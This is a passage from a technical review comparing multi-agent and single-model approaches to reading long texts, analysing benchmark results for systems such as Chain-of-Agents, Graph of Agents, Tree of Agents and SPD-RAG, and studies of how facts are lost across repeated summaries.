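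On Qasper, with 8,000-token windows, plain Llama scored 48.25, the chain 66.81 and Graph of Agents 68.05. Most of the papers need only one worker, so collaboration between workers can't explain a gain of nearly 20 points.

A likely reason is that some Qasper questions have no answer in the paper, and the model is prompted to write "unanswerable" in such cases. A manager that receives only a summary may write this more often, which earns full marks when the question has no answer. Plain Llama also scored higher on Qasper with 2,000 tokens than with 8,000, which fits this explanation. Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern: the plain model scored 69.67 and Graph of Agents scored 54.56.

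Llama with Graph of Agents and a 2,000-token window averaged 48.67 across all six sets, slightly more than the 47.92 of plain Llama with its full 128,000-token window. That lead depends on Qasper, without which Graph of Agents averages 45.2 and plain Llama 47.3.

### Tree of Agents

Graph of Agents uses one order within each group. *Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different research team than MemAgent, lets each agent try several orders.

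The system normally divides the text among five agents. Each agent reads its own chunk and records evidence and a provisional answer. It then reads what the other four wrote and selects chunks to read in full. It tries every possible order of the selected chunks, so three chunks give six orders, and it updates its evidence after each chunk. It abandons an order as soon as a chunk adds nothing useful, and it stores its notes so that it doesn't have to reread the beginning when two orders start the same way. Each agent then answers from the longest sequence of chunks it completed, and the system takes a majority vote.

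One example question is how three murder victims were connected. At first, three agents chose option C, one chose D, and the agent with the last chunk chose A, so an immediate vote would have produced C. The other four asked to read the last chunk, and then all five chose A. One agent also tried another chunk at five points in its reading and found it useful only once, after reading two particular chunks. The reading order may have made the difference, or the model may judge inconsistently.

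Yu and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions about novels, running each test three times. They used 100 questions about detective stories from DetectiveQA and 100 multi-hop questions from NovelQA. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the simple vote, each agent reads only its own chunk.

| System | Llama 3.1 8B: DetectiveQA | Llama 3.1 8B: NovelQA | DeepSeek-V3: DetectiveQA | DeepSeek-V3: NovelQA |
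|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Agents | 25.3 | 26.3 | 31.0 | 48.0 |
| Simple vote | 33.0 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
| LongAgent | 48.7 | 37.3 | – | – |
| Tree of Agents | 54.3 | 45.0 | 57.3 | 47.3 |

The chain does very badly in three of the four columns and slightly better than Tree of Agents in the last. Its low scores are partly due to its smaller chunks, which were 4,096 tokens long, compared with up to 32,000 for the five agents. When Yu and colleagues gave the Llama chain 16,000-token chunks, its accuracy rose to 45.0% on DetectiveQA and 41.0% on NovelQA. This cut Tree of Agents' lead from 29 points to 9 on DetectiveQA and from 19 to 4 on NovelQA. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, and repeating the same questions three times doesn't reduce the uncertainty from sampling them.

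Tree of Agents is also sensitive to its settings. Its accuracy on NovelQA was 45% with five agents, 28% with seven, and 25% with three. With three or seven agents, it would have scored well below the chain with larger chunks.

With DeepSeek-V3, the chain also gave no answer to 46.7% of the DetectiveQA questions, compared with 14.0% for Tree of Agents. Guessing at random among the four options on those questions would have raised the chain's score from 31% to about 43%, and Tree of Agents' from 57% to 61%, so nearly a third of the gap comes from the chain's greater reluctance to choose. Yu and colleagues interpret the low rate of missing answers as a sign that their system avoids made-up ones. Their Llama results don't support this, because Tree of Agents gave wrong answers to 44% of the DetectiveQA questions and the chain to 38%.

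The extra reading uses more tokens, and how many more depends on how well the model recognizes useless chunks. On NovelQA with DeepSeek-V3, abandoning unpromising orders and reusing notes saved 59% of the tokens, and the system used 25% more than the chain. With Llama, these steps saved 5%, and the system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the chain.

### HiGraAgent

Other systems adapt the questions they ask instead of the order in which agents read. *HiGraAgent* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from Vietnam, combines two agents, the Seeker and the Librarian, with a graph of the people, places and things in a collection of documents. The Seeker breaks the question into parts. The Librarian searches for passages, answers the parts and reports back. The Seeker then uses these answers to decide what to ask next, much as LongAgent's leader does. It can also follow several possibilities at once,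 or rephrase a question that produced nothing.

To build the graph, a language model extracts the names from every passage, merges different names for the same thing, such as "Stephen Curry" and "Steph Curry", and links each name to related names and to the passages that mention it. A search starts from the names most relevant to the question and follows the links, so it can reach a passage that doesn't resemble the question.

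Luu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of the three many-document sets, with GPT-4o mini as the model. They pooled the paragraphs for all the questions in a set into one collection, so the search was much harder than in LongBench. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 54.7% | 39.0% | 22.5% |
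| Ordinary search, one step | 87.3% | 49.8% | 34.4% |
| Graph search, one step | 93.5% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary search, two agents | 92.0% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Graph search, two agents | 93.1% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

Adding the two-agent procedure to the same ordinary search raised accuracy by 4.7 points on HotpotQA and 42.8 points on MuSiQue. This is good evidence that finding one fact before asking about the next helps when a question's facts depend on each other. On HotpotQA, a single search for the original question already finds most of what the model needs.

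The freedom to branch seems less important. DualRAG, an earlier system that Luu and colleagues describe as sequential, alternates between reasoning and searching. It scored 72.6% on MuSiQue but only 59.4% on HotpotQA. The experiment supports making the questions depend on the input, but it did not test input-dependent reading order, because none of the systems was a chain of workers reading the whole text.

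### SPD-RAG

A fixed arrangement can work well if each document contributes something separately. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) assigns one agent to each document. A coordinator that has not seen the documents turns the user's question into a list of things to look for, and all the agents receive the same list. Each agent searches its document up to five times and reports what it found, and a final agent combines the reports. The document agents work in parallel without seeing one another's findings, and the coordinator cannot ask follow-up questions.

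Akay and colleagues used 102 English questions from Loong, a benchmark of financial reports and academic papers in which every document matters to the answer. Each question came with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinated the work and combined the results, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash read the documents. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Type of question | Number | RAG | SPD-RAG | Gemini 2.5 Pro with all the text |
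|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | 27 | 69.7 | 74.2 | 86.6 |
| Compare documents | 15 | 37.7 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Sort documents into groups | 49 | 15.4 | 57.2 | 67.1 |
| Chain of reasoning | 11 | 14.8 | 44.1 | 60.9 |
| All questions | 102 | 33.0 | 58.1 | 68.0 |

SPD-RAG's large advantage over RAG comes from coverage, since a question about every document needs evidence from all of them. On the academic papers, SPD-RAG scored 60.0 and RAG scored 15.2.

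Compared with a model that read everything, the parallel agents scored almost as well on comparison questions but 16.8 points lower on questions that required a chain of reasoning. Context loss would produce this pattern. But only 11 questions required a chain of reasoning, and the reading agents used a weaker model than the one that read the full text, which could explain part of the gap. The agents also scored 12.4 points lower on finding single facts, where context loss shouldn't matter much.

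SPD-RAG cost $0.103 per question, compared with $0.273 for the full text. Most of the saving came from using a cheaper model, since total tokens fell by only 19%. SPD-RAG was slower, at 54.8 seconds against 45.6, because although the document agents work in parallel, they have to wait for the coordinator, and the final agent has to wait for them.

### Remembered facts

GPT-4o mini correctly answered more than half of the HotpotQA questions without any documents. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, because the set includes yes-or-no questions and choices between two things. But the questions are based on Wikipedia, which language models are usually trained on, so a model can often supply a missing fact from memory.

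This makes it harder to detect lost information. If a chain drops Nujoma from its summary but keeps a list of successions, the manager may still choose Pohamba based on what it learned in training about who governed Namibia. The answer counts as correct even though the notes were inadequate. Training knowledge can also hide context lost among parallel workers, so different arrangements may look more alike than they are.

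MuSiQue is less affected than HotpotQA, but GPT-4o mini's 22.5% without documents is still substantial. That rate doesn't transfer directly to Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B, and Joo and colleagues' results include no run without documents. It is therefore unclear how much of plain Llama's score of 30.33 on MuSiQue came from the eighth of the text it was given. Changing the names in the documents, as in the version of *Great Expectations* used with COSMIR, makes what a model remembers from training less useful.

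### Word overlap and judge models

Word-overlap scores are better suited to comparing the chain with Graph of Agents than to comparing either with the plain model or RAG. The two agent systems end with nearly identical instructions to the manager, so wordy answers should lower their scores by similar amounts. The plain model and RAG answer from original passages and have slightly different instructions, so gaps of one or two points between them and the agent systems could come from phrasing alone.

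Gupta and colleagues avoid word overlap for open questions because of such effects. Luu and colleagues add that word overlap can also credit wrong answers that share words with the right one, and they prefer a judge model. However, scores from different judge models may not be comparable. Akay and colleagues had to use GPT-5 as the judge because the version of GPT-4 that Loong originally relied on was no longer available, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with the published ones.

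### Small models and short texts

A stronger model can change the ranking. On NovelQA, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-V3 moved Chain-of-Agents from 19 points behind Tree of Agents to slightly ahead. On DetectiveQA, the same replacement changed the gap little. How much a chain forgets depends on how well each worker judges what to keep, so results from 8-billion-parameter models may exaggerate the weaknesses of a chain built from current models. Even the strongest models in these four comparisons date from 2025 or earlier.

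Small windows partly make up for the short texts in LongBench by increasing the number of rewrites. An average MuSiQue text read 2,000 tokens at a time needs about as many rewrites as a million-token text read 128,000 at a time. But a worker reading 128,000 tokens may well overlook a sentence, which is unlikely with 2,000, and no grouping or reading order can restore what it missed.

Chunk size also affects what a question tests. Luu and colleagues argue that the number of hops depends on both the question and how the evidence is distributed. If a single passage states that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, the first President of Namibia, the example question needs only one hop. Similarly, when two facts fall into the same chunk, one worker can connect them alone. This must happen often when a MuSiQue text is split into two or three chunks, and much less often when it is split into eight, so a question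 that tests collaboration with a small window can test ordinary reading with a larger one.

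## Experiments that vary reading order, chain length and parallelism

The overall scores of Chain-of-Agents and Graph of Agents cannot show which difference between the two systems matters. Some researchers have changed one element at a time, or nearly so. Others have followed single facts through a series of rewrites to find out when they disappear.

### Chain against parallel workers

Zhang and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2024 with text-bison, a 2023 Google model. They compared the chain with their two parallel systems: Hierarchical, in which workers filter their own reports, and Merge, in which workers vote. The scores are F1, except for QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, which is scored by the percentage of correct answers.

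| Question set | Average number of workers | Chain | Hierarchical | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.35 | 53.62 | 50.62 | 42.96 |
| MuSiQue | 2.88 | 37.09 | 29.40 | 26.66 |
| NarrativeQA | 12.45 | 25.26 | 17.04 | 11.27 |
| Qasper | 1.12 | 37.17 | 31.39 | 26.78 |
| QuALITY | 1.31 | 65.42 | 64.20 | 59.30 |

On MuSiQue, the vote did no better than text-bison alone, which scored 26.87 reading only as much of the text as fitted into its window. Zhang and colleagues attribute the chain's lead to communication between its workers.

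The Qasper scores cast doubt on this explanation. Qasper papers need 1.12 workers on average, so at most 12% of them can need more than one. For the rest, the chain and Hierarchical both consist of one worker and one manager, so there is no other worker to communicate with. The chain still led by 5.8 points, most likely because of the filter in Hierarchical, which leaves the manager with nothing if the only worker judges its chunk useless. Hierarchical uses the same filter on MuSiQue, where the chain led by 7.7 points, so context loss may explain only a small part of that lead.

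In Graph of Agents with 8,000-token windows, by contrast, effectively parallel workers beat the chain on MuSiQue. Those workers always pass on a summary. The two experiments also used different models, but together their results suggest that a short chain has no general advantage over parallel workers that report everything they find.

### The number of groups

Joo and colleagues tested chain length more directly by changing the number of groups, *k*, in Graph of Agents. With *k* = 1 the system is a single chain, though it still picks the next chunk by similarity to the question. As *k* grows, the chains get shorter and more of them run in parallel.

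The experiment covers Llama 3.1 8B with a 2,000-token window on Qasper, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Joo and colleagues also give a best value for Qwen3 8B but don't name separate question sets for it. The experiment leaves out MuSiQue, where Graph of Agents had its largest lead over the chain.

Scores rose and then fell as the number of groups, *k*, increased. Llama did best with two groups and Qwen3 with four, so the four groups used in the main comparison suited Qwen3 better. Joo and colleagues attribute the low score at *k* = 1 to forgetting, and the decline at high values, such as *k* = 8, to chains too short to build any context.

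Both explanations are plausible, but the texts are short. At 2,000 tokens per call, an average Qasper paper splits into at least three chunks, a 2WikiMultihopQA text into at least four and a HotpotQA text into at least seven. With eight groups, nearly every chunk has its own group, so this setting tests parallel workers more than short chains. The "long" chain for a Qasper paper has only three or four workers.

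The length limit on summaries could also explain both ends of the curve. Each summary has at most 256 tokens, so a second group doubles the notes that the manager can receive, and this extra room alone could explain the improvement from one group to two. Eight full summaries would take 2,048 tokens, more than the whole window, and the system cuts the middle out of any prompt that is too long, so some of the loss at *k* = 8 may come from notes that the manager never received. Testing a single chain with a limit of 1,024 tokens per summary would help to separate forgetting from lack of room.

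The quality of the grouping also matters. Both *k*-means and spectral clustering gave better scores than *k*-medoids, which Joo and colleagues used in their main experiments.

### Forwards, backwards and at random

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of their chain that changed only the reading order. One version read the chunks from last to first, and another read them in random order. They then ran the chain five times per question, either always in page order or in five random orders, and recorded the best of the five scores. Besides the question sets, the table includes QMSum, which asks for summaries of meetings, and RepoBench-P, which asks for the next line of code, each with its own scoring method.

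| Task | Page order | Reverse order | Random order | Best of five, page order | Best of five, random orders | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.62 | 51.83 | 56.05 | 67.07 | 75.73 | +8.7 |
| MuSiQue | 37.09 | 29.77 | 34.55 | 55.74 | 60.16 | +4.4 |
| NarrativeQA | 25.26 | 21.57 | 23.60 | 39.89 | 39.58 | −0.3 |
| Qasper | 37.17 | 36.60 | 37.42 | 52.74 | 52.22 | −0.5 |
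| QuALITY | 65.42 | 62.80 | 64.60 | 80.40 | 79.80 | −0.6 |
| QMSum | 16.77 | 15.91 | 16.50 | 20.81 | 20.88 | +0.1 |
| RepoBench-P | 58.25 | 55.10 | 58.43 | 63.52 | 67.80 | +4.3 |

Of the three reading orders, page order scored highest on four of the seven tasks, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this natural order works best. On NarrativeQA, the chain did best reading forwards, worse in random order and worst backwards, which makes sense because a story gives its facts in a meaningful order. On Qasper, the order hardly mattered, as one would expect when most papers fit into one chunk.

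The results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues had already shuffled the articles in both sets, so page order and reverse order are also random, and neither should have a systematic advantage. Yet page order beat reverse order by 7.3 points on MuSiQue. If that gap is due to chance, random order's 2.4-point lead on HotpotQA may be too.

#### What a better choice of order could gain

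The best-of-five scores are more informative than the averages, because an average can hide large differences between individual questions. For example, two reading orders can have the same average even if each works better on a different half of the questions.

The best of five answers is nearly always better than a single answer, even if the reading order never changes, because language models pick their words partly at random. If a chain has an even chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of five independent runs will be right 97% of the time. The best score from the five runs in page order benefits only from this randomness. The best score from the five runs in random orders also benefits whenever one order suits the question better than another. Subtracting the first score from the second gives a rough estimate of what a system could gain by choosing the best of five orders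 for each input.

The estimate is 8.7 points on HotpotQA, 4.4 on MuSiQue and 4.3 on code. It is about zero for stories, research papers and meetings. The possible gain is thus largest for collections of separate articles or files, which the chain receives in an order that has little to do with the question. Graph of Agents also had most of its lead over the chain on the sets with many documents.

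The best order also depends on the question. *Long Context Scaling* (2025) models the chunks of a text as depending on one another in ways that change with the people or things the question asks about. To find out who succeeded the first President of Namibia, a chain should read the chunk about Nujoma before the one about the succession. To find out which country Pohamba's predecessor led, it should read the same two chunks in the opposite order, so no fixed order can suit both questions.

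The estimate has several weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero for everything except the five runs in page order. Those runs therefore varied by chance in a way the others did not, and the extra randomness may also have made each of them worse. Two chunks have only two possible orders and three have six, so five random orders of a HotpotQA text often include repeats. Twelve chunks have about 479 million possible orders, so testing five on NarrativeQA does not rule out a much better one.

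A real system also can't compare its answers with the correct one. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing among several readings without it. When a language model judged which final summary was the most reliable, five random orders scored 59.17 on HotpotQA and 42.37 on MuSiQue, compared with 57.17 and 38.82 for five runs in page order. With a majority vote, random orders were only 0.8 points ahead on HotpotQA and did worse than page order on MuSiQue. On code, both methods did worse than a single chain. Both also choose after five complete readings, which takes five times the computation, whereas Graph of Agents and Chow-Liu ordering have to choose before or during a single reading.

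### Chow-Liu ordering on whole books

Gupta and colleagues tested a computed order on much longer texts. They used novels with open and multiple-choice questions, and the NarrativeQA texts longer than 256,000 tokens, each of which fills at least 32 chunks of 8,000 tokens. They compared three reading orders: page order, an order that starts with the chunks most similar to the question, and the Chow-Liu order, which starts from the most similar chunk and works outwards to related ones. All three used the same chain, with summaries of up to 8,000 tokens.

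| Model | Questions | Page order | Most similar to the question first | Chow-Liu order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | novels, open | 41.43 | 42.25 | 44.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | novels, multiple choice | 24.89 | 26.20 | 30.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | NarrativeQA | 35.72 | 38.26 | 41.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | novels, open | 51.94 | 47.96 | 54.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | novels, multiple choice | 65.22 | 67.39 | 70.29 |
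| GPT-4.1 mini | NarrativeQA | 50.16 | 50.81 | 52.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | novels, open | 59.03 | 58.56 | 60.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | novels, multiple choice | 82.84 | 84.33 | 85.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | NarrativeQA | 57.30 | 55.93 | 58.08 |

The Chow-Liu order scored highest in all nine comparisons. Its average gain over page order was 4.5 points for Qwen3-14B, 3.2 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.6 for GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three. A stronger model may be better at keeping facts whose use is not yet clear, which would make the order matter less. If so, the gain could be even smaller with current models.

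Putting the most similar chunks first beat page order in only six of the nine comparisons, and it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on open questions about novels by four points. This order can place related chunks far apart.

The multiple-choice results are firmer evidence than the scores for open questions and NarrativeQA, because they count correct answers. The other scores use a measure called answer relevance, in which a language model assesses how well an answer addresses the question. This measure does not normally take the correct answer into account, so a fluent wrong answer can score well.

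#### Why the baseline moves

Gupta and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test with two other ways of measuring similarity. Page order doesn't use similarity, so its score should have stayed the same. But with page order, GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.22% in the main test and 72.83% and 73.26% in the two repeats.

This is probably because each test covered different questions. GPT-4.1 mini's three scores in the main test correspond exactly to 90, 93 and 97 correct answers out of 138. Its scores in the other two tests fit totals of 92 and 86 questions, or multiples of these. GPT-4.1's scores in the three tests fit totals of 134, 97 and 101 questions. Qwen3-14B's page-order score is the same in all three tests and corresponds to 57 correct answers out of 229. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the differences, but they may have left out questions for which a call to one of the GPT models failed.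 Scores for the three orders can still be compared within a test, but not across tests.

In the main test, the Chow-Liu order gave GPT-4.1 three more correct answers than page order, and one more than ordering by similarity to the question. GPT-4.1 mini gained seven over page order and Qwen3-14B gained 12. Gupta and colleagues report an average relative gain of 10.68% over page order on these questions, based on gains of 21.6% for Qwen3-14B, 7.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.7% for GPT-4.1. Most of that average comes from Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy with page order was 24.89%, about what guessing among four options would give.

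#### Similarity and traversal

With an embedding model from the Qwen3 family as the similarity measure, the Chow-Liu order again beat both other orders for all three models, by 3.0 to 4.7 points over page order. With the other alternative, BM25, which compares texts by the keywords they share, the gains over page order shrank to between 1.1 and 2.6 points, and GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better with chunks ordered by similarity to the question. Joo and colleagues saw a similar effect in Graph of Agents, where choosing the next chunk with BM25 lowered scores more than choosing it with ColBERT, a different semantic method. Both systems evidently need a measure that can match related content even when the wording differs.

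Gupta and colleagues also replaced the tree with a simpler rule that starts with the chunk most similar to the question, then always moves to the unread chunk most similar to the last one. This did worse with all three models. One misleading similarity can lead the chain into an irrelevant part of the book, whereas the tree keeps returning to the neighbours of the root. However, the simpler rule both drops the tree and follows one line of chunks as far as it goes. A depth-first reading of the same tree would show which of these changes made the results worse.

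### Measuring forgetting directly

The order and group experiments record only the final answer, which can be wrong because a chain forgot a fact or because no worker ever wrote it down. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, measured these two causes separately. They ran MemAgent's chain on HotpotQA questions whose evidence was hidden in texts of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens, and checked after each rewrite whether the memory contained the correct answer. The capture rate is the share of questions whose answer entered the memory at any point. The retention rate is the share of captured answers still in memory at the end.

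Capture stayed about the same at every length, but retention fell below 30% at 896,000 tokens. Accuracy also fell, from 62.2% on the shortest texts to 21.6% on the longest. This chain used the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its accuracy was far below what Yu and colleagues reached after training a model of the same size, so it probably did not have that training. The result is the clearest evidence that an untrained chain forgets more as texts get longer.

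Li and colleagues then divided the memory into four parts, keeping the total size at 4,096 tokens, and had the model rewrite only the least recently rewritten part at each step. Retention at 896,000 tokens rose to 74% and accuracy to 49.7%. Enlarging the memory without dividing it made little difference, since a single block of 1,024 tokens retained 26.5% of the answers and one of 4,096 tokens retained less than 30%.

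A simple calculation supports the idea that the number of rewrites causes the loss. Suppose that the chunks have 5,000 tokens, as in the original MemAgent, and that the answers are spread evenly through the text. There are then about 180 rewrites, and retention of 26.5% corresponds to a survival rate of about 98% per rewrite. With four parts, each part goes through a quarter as many rewrites, so the same survival rate predicts retention of about 65%, not far from the 74% that Li and colleagues measured.

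Their method checks only for the final answer, so it misses the loss of earlier facts that lead to it. If the chain drops Nujoma and then fails to record Pohamba, the method counts this as a failure to capture the answer. It can also underestimate retention, because an answer such as "yes" may appear in one version of the notes for some other reason and vanish in the next.

#### Other kinds of rewriting

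Several studies have measured similar losses outside question answering. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate a news article into another language and back many times, and found that longer chains generally distorted it more. Translation doesn't require shortening the text, so the distortion comes from rewriting alone. When a conversation gets too long, an assistant may compact it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), three rounds of compaction, each to about a sixth of the length, lost 53 percentage points of the knowledge in the conversation.

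According to *Facts as First Class Objects*, summaries tend to drop exact values, exceptions and fine distinctions first and keep the general pattern. Multi-hop questions often depend on such details. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that a summary was more likely to keep an instruction the user gave in passing, such as a condition that a program must meet, if the instruction came near the end.

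*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured how many facts assistants lose over 50 conversations totaling about 122,000 tokens. The table gives the share of facts missing at the end for each of three kinds of memory that a model rewrites as it goes.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
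| Consolidated memory | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |

The newer models lost very little when they managed their own notes, but they could still lose most of the facts under the other two methods. With a running summary, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more than its predecessor. Better models therefore don't automatically solve the problem, and the rules for rewriting can matter more than the model. These assistants had to write their notes before they knew what anyone would ask. A worker in a chain knows the question, so it should lose fewer facts that are obviously relevant. But when a fact's relevance becomes clear only later, the worker is in much the same position as the assistants.

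*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) found no steady decline in accuracy when an agent rewrote its text memory every night for ten nights within a size limit. The agent answered between 59% and 89% of the questions correctly whether the material was one night old or ten. The limit removed about 52 details per run but never a whole item. Once the agent had recorded an item, later rewrites mostly left it unchanged. This is consistent with the results for the trained MemAgent, which did equally well wherever the key facts appeared in the text.

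#### Facts that nobody understands yet

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, suggests a way to reconcile the stable memories with the leaky ones. The experiments used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was long enough to hold all the rules. For comparison, a single agent played eight rounds with its full history. All six models learned less in the chain than alone, and after eight rounds most chains had reached only the level a single agent reached after about four.

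Liu then changed what the writer of a note could see. In the ordinary chain, the writer had the previous note and its own round. In the variant, it also had the full record of all earlier rounds, but the next player still received only 300 characters. In a third version, there were no notes and each new player received the whole record. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, its average scores, out of 5, were:

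| What the next player received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |

The single agent scored 4.24, so changing players did not hurt performance. Writing each note from the previous one accounted for 70% of the loss, and the 300-character limit accounted for most of the rest. Repeated summarizing accounted for 82% of the loss on GPT-6 Astra's ten worst games, and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

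The agents usually kept the rules they had worked out. A rule that was correct in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 87% with GPT-6 Astra. But a missing rule appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. Many rules become clear only when a player compares several rounds, and by then the observations from earlier rounds are gone because no one knew they mattered.

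The first worker in COSMIR's *Great Expectations* example had the same difficulty with the fight in the garden, and so did MemAgent with Bill Murray's older brother, although both were reading long texts rather than discovering the rules of a game. This kind of forgetting is closely related to context loss, because the worker discards a fact when it lacks the other fact that would explain it. This is why changing the reading order can reduce forgetting without shortening the chain. If the worker on the Namibian succession already has Nujoma's name, it can write down the complete answer at once, and later workers are much more likely to copy a complete answer than an unexplained detail.

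Liu asked agents to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, or to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, but neither instruction made much difference. Raising the limit on notes to 1,500 characters did help. GPT-6.1 Sol then scored 3.83 in the ordinary chain, probably because the longer notes could include observations that no one had yet explained. Raising the limit again, to 3,000 characters, brought no further gain.

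## Comparisons with a single model

Most of the comparisons so far gave every agent a small context window. A developer with access to a large window can instead send the whole text to one model. The 2024 evidence against doing this was weaker than it seemed, and models have since become much better at using long texts.

### Claude 3 with 200,000 tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested three Claude 3 models on NarrativeQA and on BookSum, a set of novels, plays and stories to summarize. They compared each model reading as much of the text as fit into its 200,000-token window with the same model running as a chain that took in 8,000 tokens at a time. They scored NarrativeQA with F1 and BookSum with a form of ROUGE.

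| Model | NarrativeQA: one call | NarrativeQA: chain | BookSum: one call | BookSum: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.17 | 18.80 | 12.04 | 13.70 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.15 | 16.51 | 12.10 | 14.96 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.56 | 23.96 | 14.00 | 17.47 |

On the NarrativeQA texts that fit completely in its context window, Claude 3 Opus scored 7.23 in one call and 24.38 as a chain of agents, so texts too long for the window don't explain the gap between the two methods.

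But the scores for one call are suspiciously low. A stronger model given the whole book scored 7 on NarrativeQA, while the older text-bison scored 11.96 with only 8,000 tokens of each text. Claude 3 Opus also did badly on short input. With 8,000 tokens of passages selected by RAG, it scored 5.86 and text-bison scored 14.20. Claude may have answered in full sentences, which lowers F1, while the chain's manager answered more briefly. Some of the chain's large lead on NarrativeQA therefore probably comes from phrasing. Its lead on BookSum is only 1.7 to 3.5 points, though it grew with the length of the book.

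Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the position of the answer matters, using 500 questions with the relevant document in different places. The single model's score varied by 6.13 points with position, and the chain's varied by 4.89. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Long texts in late 2026

The leading models now do far better on tests of this kind. In one such test, MRCR, the model must reproduce a particular one of several nearly identical passages hidden in a long text, such as the fifth. OpenAI reports that with eight such passages, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, they scored 73.8% and 96.3%.

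MRCR requires a model to find and count items in a text, but not to draw conclusions from them. Models do worse on harder tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several of the models did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but the scores of all the models collapsed on the harder versions. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

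*Recursive Language Models* (Alex Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025; not the Zhang of Chain-of-Agents) explains such results by how the amount of work grows with the text. Finding one phrase takes the same few steps of reasoning however long the text is. In OOLONG, a test based on long lists of short questions, the model has to categorize nearly every entry and then count or compare the categories, so the work grows in proportion to the length. OOLONG-Pairs requires considering pairs of entries, so doubling the text quadruples the work. GPT-5 could find a single phrase at any length it accepted, but it scored 44% on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens and 0.1 out of 100 on OOLONG-Pairs with only 32,000. A model that scores well on MRCR may therefore still be bad at counting entries in a long text.

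Notes and memories do not always help with such dense tasks. *AgentLongBench* (2026) uses puzzles whose evidence is in long logs from software tools. Grok-4.1 kept its score above 50 even at two million tokens, while the open models' scores fell to almost nothing by one million. The paper also tested the open model Qwen3-30B with several kinds of external memory, and the model did better without them at most lengths. Any earlier constraint can matter in these puzzles, so a memory that omits one may make the puzzle unsolvable.

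### Equal thinking budgets

A team of agents often writes many more tokens than a single model, so it may do better just because it uses more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford University try to remove this advantage by giving both the same budget of thinking tokens, meaning the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The budget excludes the prompt and the answer. The single agent can use the whole budget in one call, while a team has to divide it among its members.

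The questions come from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue, both sets of multi-hop questions. The models are Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets, for three of the six budgets.

| System | How it works | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
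|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | one call | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | a planner writes steps, and workers carry them out in order | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks | workers solve independent parts of the question | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Roles | two solvers, a fact finder and a skeptic work in parallel | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | two agents answer, then criticize each other | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
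| Ensemble | several agents answer, and a judge picks one answer | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, no system has much room for reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent has a clear lead. With 10,000, three of the teams are within a point of it, which is closer to a draw than the title suggests. The single agent also doesn't lead with every model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored 44.4% at 1,000 tokens and the single agent 41.3%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

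The budget is an upper limit, and the systems used different amounts of it. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3 used an average of 1,462 as a single agent, 1,811 as a sequential team and 6,230 as an ensemble. The ensemble used about four times as many tokens as the single agent but scored 2.6 points lower.

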